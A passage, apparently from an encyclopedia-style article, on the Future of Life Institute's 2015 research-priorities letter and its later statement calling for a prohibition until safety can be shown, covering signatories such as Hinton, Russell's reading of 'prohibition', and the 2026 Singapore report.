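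Russell, Bengio and Wozniak also signed the new statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed in 2023. FLI's page for *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, about twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter. FLI followed it in March 2026 with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which opposes replacing people with machines in more and more roles.

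The statement does not specify who would enforce a prohibition, how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project, or how scientists could agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it. Russell said it was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That is a generous reading of "prohibition", though the conditions for lifting it partly support him.

The 2015 agenda asked nobody to stop anything, so it was wrong to call it "anti-AI", though people who did may feel that FLI has since proved them right. The refusals of 2023 show that many of the agenda's supporters had wanted only what it asked for. FLI did not give up on research either. Seven people affiliated with it, including Tegmark and Tallinn, are named in the 2026 Singapore report, which does not call for a prohibition. Research of the kind listed in that report would help decide whether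 the prohibition in the 2025 statement could ever end.
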